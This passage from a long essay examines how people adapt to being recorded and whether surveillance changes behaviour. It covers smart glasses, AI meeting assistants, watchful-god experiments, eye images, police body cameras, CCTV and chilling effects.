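Given these numbers, at least nine people must have both got used to the recording and taken steps to avoid it. The researchers think people got used to it because of those steps, and minded the system less once it no longer captured what they most wanted to keep private.

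Antti Oulasvirta, who led the study, said these changes "made the home fragile" because any unexpected social event could expose the new habits or make them impossible. For example, someone who makes private phone calls on the balcony might have to explain the habit to a friend who comes to stay in winter. One household never found a tolerable arrangement and left the study after six months, saying the loss of privacy had become unbearable.

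Twelve people are too few to show how common any of this is. Ten of them got used to the recording, but even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with anywhere from about half to nearly all of the population doing so. These participants had volunteered by answering an internet advertisement, and people who dread cameras presumably didn't apply.

The participants also knew who was watching and why, and Oulasvirta's team found that this knowledge made the recording feel less threatening. They most feared that the footage would reach the authorities, their friends or their employers, or that someone would edit it to misrepresent them. A person who buys a television that tracks what she watches doesn't get that reassurance, and as Oulasvirta told CNN, "Nobody volunteers for that." But the experiment was more intrusive in another way, because it filmed people naked in their homes,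 which few televisions do. It is better evidence of how people adapt to recording than of how much recording they will tolerate.

### Habit, resignation and wrong guesses about other people

People who do nothing about being recorded may have stopped noticing it, may think resistance is useless, or may wrongly believe that everyone else is content with it. These three states look the same from outside, and a person can easily move from one to another.

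The simplest way people get used to being recorded is habituation, a weakening response to something met repeatedly. *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (Dencik and Cable, 2017) draws on ten focus groups held in England and Wales in 2015, with 52 participants. A man in the London group said that people who live in a city are used to cameras and often walk past them without noticing. The computer scientist Bob Briscoe told CNN that people become complacent because they have given up their privacy countless times and hardly ever suffered for it. Learning from experience in this way works less well for records than for dogs or busy roads, where any harm comes quickly. Someone can lose a job over a post they wrote ten years earlier.

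People who have got used to being recorded can also start reacting to it again when something changes. Viewers of Ring's Super Bowl advert objected to a feature that already existed, and a visitor could make the Helsinki participants notice their cameras again. This suggests that people's objections to recording usually remain after they get used to it, even if those objections no longer show.

Digital resignation means going along with data collection one dislikes because resistance seems useless. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, call this a rational response, since reading every privacy policy would take a user many hours and probably change nothing. They also argue that companies encourage resignation, for example through jargon and misleading labels. Many people assume that a site with a "privacy policy" doesn't share their data, though the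 policy may exist to say that it does. Their theory doesn't require any executive to have planned this effect.

Dencik and Cable found a good deal of resignation in Britain. They asked why the public had reacted so quietly to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which revealed mass data collection by American and British intelligence agencies. To avoid attracting people with strong views, they told participants only that the discussion would be about digital media. Few participants knew what Snowden had leaked, and several confused him with other leakers. After hearing a summary, many were uneasy but didn't expect to be able to do anything. One young man said, "It's just going to happen. Get used to it, I guess."

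Dencik and Cable separately interviewed eleven political activists, who were often just as fatalistic. Someone from the Campaign Against Arms Trade said the leaks had not changed how the group worked, because they confirmed what people already suspected. Some activists preferred to discuss certain plans face to face. Others avoided encryption because they wanted their groups to be open to newcomers and thought encryption would make the groups look secretive.

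Dencik and Cable use the term "surveillance realism" to describe how people are uneasy about surveillance but can't imagine a workable alternative. They conclude that the public felt "resignation, not consent". This slightly oversimplifies their evidence, since many participants also thought surveillance was justified against terrorism and crime. The young Muslims in the study were more critical, and one woman said it was obvious that the government was targeting Muslims. People probably approve of surveillance more readily when they expect it to target other people.

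In the study's group of retired people in Manchester, participants also associated encryption with people who were "up to something". This suspicion of people who refuse to be recorded is a small sign of full normalisation.

Making refusal easy should show whether people approve of being tracked or are only resigned to it, and Apple ran something like this test in 2021. Until then, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps and websites unless users found the setting that stopped it. Apple then made each app ask permission, and by most industry estimates well under half of users agreed. Most users had put up with the tracking for years, so their earlier inaction was poor evidence that they liked it. The wording of Apple's question may have pushed some people towards refusing, but many had apparently lacked only an easy way to refuse.

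The third explanation is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject something but believe that most of the others accept it. Each keeps quiet, and the others take the silence as agreement.

In Saudi Arabia, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men in their sample supported women's right to work outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told some of the men the true figure, those men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. So correcting a mistaken belief about other people can change behaviour, at least in that case.

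There is less evidence that this happens with recording. A Pew Research Center survey in 2013 found that 86% of Americans were willing to discuss the Snowden leaks in person, but only 42% of those who used Facebook or Twitter would post about them there. People were more willing to speak when they thought their audience agreed with them. This reluctance to speak would allow mistaken beliefs about other people's views to last, but the survey doesn't show that people held any. To find out, researchers would have to ask people whether they mind a particular kind of recording and how many of their neighbours they think mind it, then compare the answers.

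### Asking the right question in a survey

Asking only whether people "accept" data collection lumps all of these groups together. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper did better in a 2015 survey of about 1,500 Americans. They asked whether people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and whether they had come to accept that they had little control. They counted people who agreed with both statements as resigned. In the survey, 84% wanted control, 65% had come to accept that they had little, and 58% agreed with both.

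A fuller survey would include a question about whether people would stop the recording if they could do so with one tap and lose nothing. People who approve of it would leave it on, and people who are resigned to it would switch it off. People who are used to it might do either, and might not know which until they were asked. The survey should also name the device, the place and who gets the data. In an older Pew survey, slightly more than half of Americans accepted cameras at work as a safety measure, but only about a quarter accepted a thermostat at home that recorded their comings and goings.

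Recent polls about AI and personal data suggest resignation, though few use this design. In Pew's 2023 survey on data privacy, about eight in ten Americans who had heard of AI expected companies to use it on personal information in ways that would make people uncomfortable. About six in ten doubted that anything they did to protect their data would make much difference. In Pew's broader 2025 survey on AI, about six in ten wanted more control over how it is used in their lives, and more than half felt they had little or none. These results don't fit well with happy acceptance, but they also don't show what people would give up for more control.

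Polls on newer devices can be much less reliable. Horne's *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026), an Android Authority article, included a June 2026 reader poll on face recognition in smart glasses. Of just 69 votes, 68% went to "Oh hell no!" and 14% to allowing it only for people the wearer already knows. All the votes came from readers who chose to respond to a poll beneath an alarming article.

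### From Google Glass to seven million pairs a year

Most of these surveys are about respondents' own data, but smart glasses also record bystanders. Bystanders bear most of the risk while the wearer benefits, so sales of the glasses can't measure whether bystanders approve.

Google Glass was the first famous attempt to sell a camera worn on the face. Google began selling the headset, which also had a small screen above one eye, to early users in 2013 for $1,500. People nearby couldn't easily tell whether it was recording. A Seattle bar had banned it before the first buyers received theirs. Google refused to approve face-recognition apps that spring, and in 2014 it advised wearers not to be "creepy or rude (aka, a 'Glasshole')". It stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015, although a version for workplaces lasted until 2023.

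Privacy objections only partly explain why Google Glass failed, though people often describe its failure as a victory for privacy. Glass was also expensive and odd-looking, and it did little that a phone couldn't. Those problems would have hurt sales even if nobody had minded the camera.

The tech industry spent about a decade trying and mostly failing to sell smart glasses before they took off, according to *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans* (Klosowski, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Meta's glasses look like ordinary Ray-Bans and cost around $250. Meta's manufacturing partner, EssilorLuxottica, reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025, according to the student journal article *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026).

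Seven million buyers is a lot for a gadget, but fewer than one person in a thousand worldwide. Sales figures also leave out the people the cameras pass. If each pair passed fifty strangers a day, the glasses would pass strangers 350 million times a day. Their ordinary look helped make them acceptable to buyers, which solved Glass's problem for wearers, but it made the problem worse for everyone else because bystanders are less likely to notice the cameras.

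The glasses can describe a room to a blind person or warn her of a hazard while leaving her hands free for a cane. A rule that treats her like someone filming strangers for Instagram would take away that help and protect few people.

Others use them to film people who would object. University of Sydney researchers looked at 350 publicly available Instagram videos, and about 60% involved men secretly recording women in public places, according to the Thai news site Thairath Online. This shows that some wearers secretly film people for an audience, but not what share of wearers do, because the sample includes only videos that people chose to post.

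### What bystanders and makers bargain over

Meta's main safeguard for bystanders is a small light that comes on when its glasses record. Horne notes that by 2026 people were modifying the glasses to disable it. People could also cover the light after starting to record. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta made the light harder to tamper with in July, but was also testing "super-sensing" glasses that stay on all the time. An update on 27 August made existing glasses stop recording as soon as something blocked the light.

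The update closed a loophole, but a light only works if people notice it, know what it means and can do something about it. A passenger who sees the light come on opposite her on a train can look away, move or start an argument. If glasses ran all day with the light on, she would soon learn to ignore it. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), from the board of European data protection regulators, notes that people may object even when they can recognise the glasses, because the possibility of being filmed makes them uncomfortable, and that they may then behave less spontaneously.

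Face recognition would change the bystander's position more than a better camera would. Collins describes how two Harvard students in 2024 combined Meta's glasses with PimEyes, a face search engine, and public databases to identify strangers and find details such as their workplaces, relatives and home addresses. In several cases they went up to the person and confirmed the details in conversation. All the parts were already on sale or online, so Meta didn't need to build anything new.

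In June 2026, WIRED found code for a face-recognition feature called NameTag in the app that runs Meta's smart glasses. The feature was not switched on, and Meta said it was only exploring the idea. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code had been in the app since January. It could turn faces into biometric signatures and store the ones it didn't recognise on the wearer's phone, so a wearer could have kept a record of a passer-by without ever learning her name.

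Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's report and denied that the timing was related, though a coincidence seems unlikely. Meta could also easily restore the code. In 2021, after years of criticism and a $650 million settlement in Illinois, it said it would shut down face recognition on Facebook and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Less than five years later it was preparing the feature again, this time for its glasses. In CTV News' *Norway to crack down on use of smart glasses*, Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council called the feature's arrival in the glasses "only a matter of time" and urged shops to stop selling them until the law was clear.

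Governments and building owners have mostly responded by limiting where smart glasses are allowed. New York banned them from all 1,240 of its state courts from 20 July 2026. The ban includes prescription smart glasses, so people who need them to see have to bring an ordinary pair. The News International's *Smart glasses face bans over privacy concerns* (2026) lists restrictions in English and Welsh courts, British cinemas and Australian government workplaces. The Indian state of Maharashtra was planning its own rules in July. By mid-November, some schools had also banned the glasses, according to *Some places have already banned AI glasses* (Parvez, 2026).

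Norway's plan goes furthest. In October its government proposed a temporary ban on AI glasses in places such as schools, healthcare facilities, parks and beaches, according to Business Standard's *Norway proposes temporary ban on AI glasses in public spaces* (2026). People could still use the glasses privately and film anyone who consents, according to The Express Tribune's *Norway to propose temporary ban on AI glasses in some public places* (2026). An expert group will advise on permanent rules. Parks and beaches have no door where a guard could check people's glasses, so other visitors would have to do most of the enforcing.

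EU data protection law already applies to some of what wearers do, as the board's statement sets out. A tourist who films a market and sends the clip only to her sister is normally exempt, because this is a purely personal activity. If she posts the clip on a public account, she becomes responsible for the data of everyone in it and has duties such as informing them. If she asks the glasses' AI about a building and it analyses an image that includes passers-by, the company providing the AI may also be responsible, even if she is exempt. If the company is responsible, it can't simply leave it to her to inform the passers-by.

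This puts some of the burden on a company that regulators can identify and fine. But the board describes its views as preliminary, and it doesn't explain how a company could inform a stranger who appears in one frame. A light would show her that someone was filming, but not which company had analysed her picture or whether that company had kept it.

Alex Ambrose disagrees with the calls for new bans. In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose describes these calls as part of a "tech panic cycle". Ambrose argues for using existing laws against misuse and passing a general federal privacy law, rather than making rules just for smart glasses.

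A case in Boston supports part of this argument. According to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026), witnesses told police in August 2026 that a man had recorded children at a spray pool with a phone and camera sunglasses. When people confronted him, he took the glasses off and tried to break them. Prosecutors didn't need a law about glasses to charge him with photographing children's intimate parts, and he has pleaded not guilty. But the police became involved because people noticed the camera, and a law against secret filming does little for people who never find out they were filmed.

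The News International reports that more than 70 people who bought Meta's glasses and appeared in recordings from them have sued the company, saying workers saw intimate images of them. Some may have thought they were only using a camera, even though they also appeared in the footage.

### Pendants and meeting assistants

AI pendants and wristbands have no camera but listen for longer. They record conversations so that software can transcribe and summarise them, or so that a chatbot can comment on the wearer's day. Amazon bought one maker, Bee, in 2025, and Meta bought another, Limitless, that December. Bee said it deleted the audio after transcribing it. Deleting the audio prevents anyone from replaying a friend's voice, but the wearer still has a searchable account of what the friend said.

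The pendant called Friend had a worse reception. Its maker spent more than $1 million on advertisements in the New York subway in 2025, and people covered many of them with graffiti about surveillance and loneliness. The graffiti is evidence that some New Yorkers were hostile, though the founder said he had left white space on the posters to invite comments.

In the United States, the law on recording conversations varies by state. Federal law allows someone to record a conversation if one participant agrees, and that participant can be the person recording. About a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree. So a woman wearing a recording pendant in New York can usually record her conversation with a friend at lunch without telling him, but in California she would need his consent. Neither rule gives her a general right to record a private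 conversation at the next table, though a sensitive microphone might pick it up.

Meeting assistants, which record and summarise video calls, have met less resistance than recording glasses. The assistant often appears in the list of participants, who may also be told that the call is being recorded. They get better notice than a bystander in the street, but it is harder for them to say no. A junior employee who joins late would have to interrupt her manager and ask him to remove a tool that several colleagues find useful. If she says nothing, those colleagues may conclude that she is happy to be recorded, and she may conclude the same about them.

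Some people have objected to being recorded or to how their recordings might be used. In August 2025 a Californian filed a proposed class action against Otter.ai, which makes one of these assistants, alleging that it recorded people who weren't its customers without their proper consent and used their conversations to train its software. In 2023, users noticed that Zoom's new terms seemed to let the company train AI on their video calls. After an outcry, Zoom changed the terms to rule out using customers' audio, video and chats for this.

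### Steady acceptance or repeated bargaining?

These cases look more like repeated bargaining than steady acceptance. Public anger probably helped end sales of Glass to consumers, and it changed Zoom's terms and stopped Ring's partnership with Flock. It also changed Recall, a Windows feature Microsoft announced in May 2024 that took a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users could search their past activity. After security researchers showed how easily an intruder could read the stored data, Microsoft delayed the launch, encrypted the data and left the feature off by default.

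Companies now try to prevent such reactions. In November 2026 Google, which had more reason than most to expect them, promoted the privacy policies for its own smart glasses. The journalist Cherlynn Low called some of these policies "genuinely good" in *Google really needs you to know it cares about smart glasses privacy* (2026).

But even after bargaining, the two sides may not end up where they started. Recall went on sale in 2025 in revised form. Meta kept the camera in its glasses and dropped a feature that nobody had yet used. Companies usually concede the most alarming and easily pictured part of a product, while the rest stays on the market and becomes more familiar. They can also try again later, as Meta did with face recognition, and people who object have to notice each new attempt.

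Camera phones are a rough precedent. In the early 2000s many gyms and courts banned them, and some people expected them to end privacy in public. Hardly anyone now objects to a phone on the street, but filming in a changing room is still unacceptable nearly everywhere. For some twenty years, phones sold in Japan and South Korea have generally made a shutter sound that the owner can't switch off, to alert bystanders. Smart glasses could become accepted in the same way, with a recording light that nobody can disable and certain places where people are expected to take them off.

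The comparison is less reassuring about face recognition and constant recording. People usually have to raise a phone to film with it, and others can see them do it. If glasses never stopped sensing, bystanders would not see filming begin and would lose that chance to object. At the Boston pool, strangers felt entitled to confront a man they believed was filming, and he had to explain himself. In a meeting with an AI assistant, the person who has to explain is more often the one who wants the recording to stop.

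## Whether being watched makes people behave better

Many people put up with cameras because they expect others to behave better when they are being recorded. Larry Ellison, chairman of the software company Oracle, predicted in September 2024 that constant recording and reporting would keep citizens "on their best behavior".

Ellison was speaking in a question-and-answer session at a meeting for financial analysts (Oracle, 2024). His remarks, which 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* quotes at length, were mostly about the police. He described a body camera that officers can't really switch off. If an officer asks for privacy in the bathroom, the camera keeps recording, but nobody can see that part without a court order. AI monitors the video and alerts the chief or sheriff if something goes wrong. His example was Memphis, where five officers beat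 a man to death in 2023. Under his system, he said, that "can't happen because it'd be on TV at headquarters".

But the Memphis officers were already on camera. Their body cameras and a police camera on a nearby pole filmed the beating, which is how the public saw it. Hetzner (2024), in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, adds the case of Danny Torres, a Miami-Dade officer whose department suspended him after his colleagues' body cameras showed him using excessive force on the football player Tyreek Hill. Torres presumably knew his colleagues were wearing cameras.

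Ellison could fairly reply that nobody was watching these videos live. But this means recording alone isn't enough, and someone has to read the record and act on it. Much of the research on being watched has the same complication.

### Reminding people of God

The review *Religion and Morality* summarises a theory about belief in watchful gods by the psychologist Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues. According to the theory, cheats are easy to catch in a small community where people know each other, but can hide among strangers in a large one. Belief in a god who sees and punishes everything would have discouraged them, so groups that held this belief prospered and it spread. Chitragupta would fit this theory well.

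In 2007, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan tested whether religious words make people more generous, in an experiment on 50 people. Half of them first unscrambled ten short sentences, five of which contained a religious word such as "divine". This technique, called priming, is meant to bring an idea to mind without people noticing. Everyone then received ten one-dollar coins and could leave any number for a stranger. People who had seen the religious words left $4.22 on average, while those who had done no sentence task left $1.84. In a second experiment, words about secular authority also increased giving.

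These would be large effects for five words, and attempts to repeat them have failed. In 2015, Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough repeated the study with 650 people and published their plan in advance. People gave $4.28 after seeing religious words and $4.49 after seeing neutral ones. *God Is Watching You*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, also lists a failed attempt with Japanese students.

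Shariff and Norenzayan replied that Gomes and McCullough's subjects were unusually generous to begin with. Those in the neutral group gave away 45% of their money, compared with 14–33% in earlier experiments, so there was less selfishness for a reminder of God to reduce. Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough (2018) addressed this objection in *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers*. They ran the game online, where players could be almost certain they were anonymous, and in one version players could also take money from the stranger. The hidden religious words still had no effect, even on religious people.

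Asking people to write an essay about God and their religion made believers slightly more generous. Thinking about God may have caused this, but the essay may also have led participants to guess what the researchers hoped to see. The effect was no stronger among people who saw God as punishing, which is some evidence against the theory that it comes from fear of punishment.

A meta-analysis pooled the results of 25 experiments on religious priming and helpful behaviour and found a small positive effect. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that don't, and researchers disagree about how to correct for this. One correction made the effect smaller, and another left it indistinguishable from zero.

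### Believers in fifteen societies

Unscrambling a few sentences is a poor substitute for a lifetime of believing that a god is watching. In 2016, the anthropologist Benjamin Purzycki and his colleagues had 591 people in eight communities play a game, and compared players with different beliefs. *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 2,228 people, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to Hindus in Mauritius, India and Fiji.

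In the main game, a player sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. One cup was for herself and the other was for a stranger of the same religion in a distant village. For each coin, she silently chose a cup and then rolled the die. One colour meant the coin should go into the cup she had chosen, and the other meant the opposite cup. Nobody else knew her choice, so she could cheat on any roll without being caught. Honest players would average 15 coins in each cup, which let the researchers estimate cheating across a group.

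The researchers also asked players whether their god could see what people did and would punish them. Players who scored highest on these questions had 26% higher odds of giving a coin to the stranger than those who scored lowest. That means nearly two more coins from a player who would otherwise have given 13 or 14. When the choice was between the stranger and someone from the player's own community, the odds were 22% higher. Believers in watchful, punishing gods also gave the stranger more in a simpler game, where players divided ten coins as they liked.

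People who believe in such gods may differ from their neighbours in other ways. Lang and his colleagues allowed for age, sex, poverty and several other factors, but they could not randomly assign religion. They instead randomly chose some players to be reminded of religion by playing in a temple or beside religious images. These players were no fairer to the distant believer than players who got no reminder. The researchers suggest this was because players were already close to an even split, much as Shariff and Norenzayan had argued about Gomes and McCullough's subjects. Reminders did help strangers of another religion slightly, which the researchers had not predicted.

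(Even a study of honesty needs supervision. Two research assistants at one site made up data, and the team had to discard the results of 72 participants.)

There is a bigger problem with applying these findings to cameras, because a camera only records people and someone else has to punish them. Nearly everyone thought their god could see them, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of expecting punishment.

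Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, used data from the same project to ask whether it matters what a god cares about. They had people list what angered their god, and measured how much of each list concerned harm or benefit to others. People whose gods cared more about such things did not reliably play more fairly. Belief that a god punished people and, especially, that it knew a lot was generally associated with fairer play. A god's anger at murder may have no obvious bearing on a game with coins and cups, but the result was the same when they counted only offences such as refusing to share.

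Other studies disagree too. Bendixen and colleagues mention one among the Ik of Uganda, in which people reminded of supernatural punishment gave more to a needy member of their community. Another found no clear link between such beliefs and donations, and attributed the donations to people's concern for their reputation. The games suggest that belief in a god who sees and punishes may make people somewhat fairer to strangers, but they don't show that a brief reminder of being watched has much effect.

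### Did watching gods come first?

In 2019, the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and his colleagues used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to study when gods who punish wrongdoing first appeared. They reported in *Nature* that these gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. This is evidence against the idea that watchful gods made large societies possible, because the gods should then appear in the historical record before those societies grew.

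Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues found a serious flaw in this analysis (*Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, 2021). The databank listed the presence of moralizing gods as unknown for 490 of the 801 data points, or 61%. Whitehouse's team had counted all of these as absent without explaining this in the paper's methods. Most of the unknowns came from smaller societies, many without writing. In Hawaii, for example, the analysis dated the first appearance of these gods to when Europeans arrived and wrote about them. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by one century, the result reversed.

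Whitehouse's team retracted the paper, corrected the errors and expanded the data. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021), they again concluded that the largest increases in complexity came before moralising religion. Related work by the same group, summarised by the Complexity Science Hub, suggests that warfare and plentiful resources encouraged both large societies and moralising religion, and that neither directly caused the other.

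Both sides have a stake in the answer. Whitehouse and his colleagues were defending a finding they had retracted, and Beheim's co-authors included Norenzayan and Shariff, whose theory that finding contradicted. More data may not settle the question, because beliefs held before people had writing may have left no trace.

Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing*, argue that people support ideas of supernatural punishment when they think others won't cooperate without them. On this account, belief in watchful gods can spread even if it doesn't improve anyone's conduct. Similarly, a town council could buy cameras because residents feel sure that other residents need watching.

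### Pictures of eyes

In 2006, the behavioural scientists Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts published an experiment they had run in their department's coffee room at Newcastle University. Staff were supposed to pay for tea, coffee and milk by putting money in an honesty box. For ten weeks, the picture above the price list alternated weekly between flowers and a pair of eyes. In the weeks with eyes, people paid nearly three times as much for each litre of milk they used.

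The study became famous, but it covered only ten weeks in one room, with 48 potential contributors. Later researchers tried pictures of eyes in many other settings. In 2017, Stefanie Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses of experiments on generosity, one on how much people gave and the other on whether they gave anything. Neither found that artificial signs of being watched had an effect.

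Two years later, Keith Dear and colleagues pooled 15 experiments, with 2,035 participants in total, on antisocial behaviour such as littering and cheating. Pictures of eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%. At that rate, if 20 out of 100 people would otherwise drop litter, about 13 would do so in front of the eyes.

These two results can both be right. Few people think there is a rule about how much to give a stranger in a psychology experiment, so feeling watched doesn't push them toward any particular amount. Most people know they shouldn't litter, and seeing a pair of eyes may remind them of it. The honesty box is probably more like littering, because drinking the milk without paying is a small theft.

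The difference could also reflect which studies journals published. There were only fifteen experiments, so if a few failures went unpublished, the true effect could be much smaller than 35%. The explanation based on clear rules makes sense, but researchers would need to test both kinds of behaviour in the same setting to confirm it.

Nettle and colleagues also tested whether pictures of eyes deter bicycle thieves. At three places on a university campus, they put up signs showing staring eyes and a warning that someone was watching. Thefts there fell by 62% over the following year, but thefts elsewhere on the campus rose by 65%, apparently because the thieves had moved to other bicycle racks. A study that measured only the racks with signs would have missed this increase and made the signs look very successful.

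A picture also can't report anyone, and people may learn to ignore it. Adam Sparks and Pat Barclay found in 2013 that pictures of eyes made people more generous after a brief look but not after a long one. Northover's results cast some doubt on whether the eyes had any effect to begin with, but this pattern is what we would expect if people got used to them. Real cameras might keep their effect for longer if people sometimes see the footage lead to consequences.

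### Police officers with cameras

The first well-known trial of body cameras took place in Rialto, California, in 2012 and 2013. For a year, researchers randomly chose the shifts on which the town's 54 frontline officers would wear cameras. Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without. Complaints against the police fell by about 90% from the year before.

Supporters of body cameras cited these results worldwide, but they include only 25 uses of force. If cameras made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. The drop in complaints is even harder to interpret because it is a comparison between two years, and something besides the cameras may have changed. The same officers also worked shifts with and without cameras, so habits they formed on camera could have carried over to the other shifts, which would make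 the cameras look less effective than they were.

The largest test was in Washington DC, where David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock worked with the city's police to randomly choose which of 2,224 officers got body cameras. They followed all the officers for at least seven months and published the results in 2019. Officers with cameras used force and drew complaints about as often as officers without them. The researchers couldn't distinguish the small differences from zero.

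This is much stronger evidence than Rialto's, although it doesn't prove that cameras never help. Officers without cameras often worked alongside colleagues who had them, so cameras may have influenced both groups. Officers with cameras might report minor uses of force that they would once have left out, which could hide a real improvement. Washington's police had already spent years reforming how they used force, so there may have been less bad behaviour to prevent than in other cities. A trial of about 400 officers in Las Vegas found less force and fewer complaints among those with cameras. But when Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies in 2020, they found no consistent effect on force.

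404 Media is therefore broadly right that body cameras make no consistent difference to how police behave. The article attributes this to officers often escaping severe consequences when they are filmed committing brutality. This is plausible, but none of these trials tested it. Researchers would have to vary what happened to officers after they were filmed misbehaving, which few police unions would accept.

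Some evidence supports Ellison's wish to stop officers from switching their cameras off. Barak Ariel, who had led the Rialto research, and his colleagues combined ten trials and found no overall effect on force. They then separated the trials by how closely officers had followed the instructions. Where officers kept their cameras on and told people they were being recorded, force was 37% lower than without cameras. Where officers chose when to record, it was 71% higher. But the researchers had not randomly assigned anyone to follow the instructions, so following them may not explain the difference. Officers may have switched their cameras on when they expected trouble, or the more disciplined departments may have differed in other ways.

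The same ten trials weaken the part of Ellison's claim about citizens. Assaults on officers were 15% more common on shifts with cameras. Officers with video evidence may simply have been readier to report assaults, and it would be odd if cameras made people more violent. But the trials provide no evidence that members of the public were on their best behaviour.

### Cameras on streets and roads

Street cameras seem to prevent some crime. In 2019, Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras, compared with similar areas without them. In car parks it fell by 37%, but there was no significant effect on violent crime.

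A car thief who notices a camera can choose another car park, but someone who starts a fight outside a pub at closing time is less likely to consider who might be watching. Car parks also have few exits, and their owners often improve the lighting or hire guards when they install cameras, so the cameras may not account for the whole drop in crime there. Most of the studies were not randomised, and cities often install cameras after crime has been unusually high, when it was likely to fall anyway.

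Piza and his colleagues found larger effects where staff actively monitored the cameras. An earlier experiment by Piza in Newark, New Jersey, is a better test of this because all the areas it compared had cameras. In some areas, chosen at random, the police added an extra operator to watch the screens and assigned patrol cars to respond only to what the operators saw. Violent crime and disorder fell in those areas compared with the other areas. The experiment can't separate the effect of the watching from that of the patrol cars, and in practice the operator would be of little use without them.

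Speed cameras do more than record drivers. A machine checks the record against the posted limit, and drivers caught speeding are usually fined. A 2010 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical and public-health evidence, covered 35 studies of speed enforcement, mostly with cameras. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11–44% in the studies that measured them. Many of the studies had weak designs, but their results were consistently in the same direction.

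Few kinds of recording are as easy to comply with as a speed camera. A driver approaching one knows what it measures, what the limit is and roughly what exceeding it will cost her. She can avoid the fine by slowing down, although she may speed up again after passing the camera.

### AI that reviews the footage

Police departments record far more video than supervisors could ever watch, so officers can usually assume that nobody will look at theirs. AI could change this. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used software to score how respectfully officers spoke in transcripts of body-camera recordings from nearly a thousand traffic stops in Oakland, California. They found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones, even allowing for the seriousness of the offence and the outcome of the stop. Supervisors who watched a few videos at random could easily have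 missed this pattern.

Members of the group later used recordings from Oakland to evaluate a training course, and found that officers communicated better with drivers after taking it. This is good evidence that AI can help a department measure behaviour, but since the improvement followed training, it doesn't show that AI review makes officers behave better. To test Ellison's system, researchers would need to give every officer the same camera and randomly choose whose footage the AI reports to a supervisor. They would also need to record what supervisors did with the reports, because a supervisor who receives fifty a day may stop opening them.

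Ellison imagines a faster system that raises an alarm during the incident. The beating in Memphis lasted about three minutes. A chief who got the alert at once might have had time to shout at his officers over the radio, but not to send anyone to stop them. The alarm would more likely have worked by deterring officers, if they knew from experience that it went off reliably and that the chief would punish them. The technology can't ensure that punishment, and a department that has ignored complaints about an officer for years could also ignore alerts about him.

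Beating a man who is lying on the ground clearly breaks the rules, but "best behavior" is much vaguer, especially for the citizens in Ellison's forecast, who have no supervisor or handbook to define it. 404 Media describes police drones watching house parties, noisy teenagers and someone bouncing a ball against a garage. People can slow down for a speed camera because they know the limit, but if they don't know what the software will report, their safest course is to avoid anything that might look suspicious, including things they have every right to do.

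## What people stop saying and looking up

People who want to avoid suspicion may stay away from a march or decide not to type a question. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they may be watched or punished. The effect is hard to study because researchers are looking for things that didn't happen.

The idea of a chilling effect became prominent in the 1950s and 1960s, when the US Supreme Court struck down anti-communist laws so broad that cautious people might have given up lawful activities to be safe. Scholars still disagree about why people hold back, and their explanations lead to different predictions.

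### Punishment, judgement or conformity

In 1978 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that chilling effects come from fear of legal punishment. Laws are vague and courts make mistakes, so an innocent person may still face an investigation, a lawyer's bill and a small chance of conviction. If he is right, people should avoid only what the state might punish, and clearer laws should lead them to resume the lawful activities they had avoided.

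Other scholars put more weight on what people think of each other. In the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the "spiral of silence", people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view look rarer than it is and leads more of those who share it to keep quiet too. On this account, people keep quiet because of their audience rather than the law, and a permanent record adds future readers to that audience. The journalist Justin Hendrix says in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (Hendrix, 2026) that many of the graduate students he teaches avoid political discussion online in case it damages their careers or personal lives. Daniel Solove's work on privacy adds related fears, such as being labelled a deviant by the state or having personal data leaked.

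The Canadian legal scholar Jonathon Penney thinks these accounts overstate how much people calculate. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) and a later book, *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2025), he argues that people who feel watched and are unsure how to behave follow the norms of a group they identify with, often without noticing. On this view, surveillance changes what people say more often than it silences them. Kaminski and Witnov (2015) made a similar argument earlier in *The Conforming Effect*.

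Penney expects the effect to grow with observation, uncertainty, how personal a threat is, and the power of whoever makes it. In his interview with Hendrix, he says American immigration agents exploit this when they tell protesters they are now in a database that may not exist.

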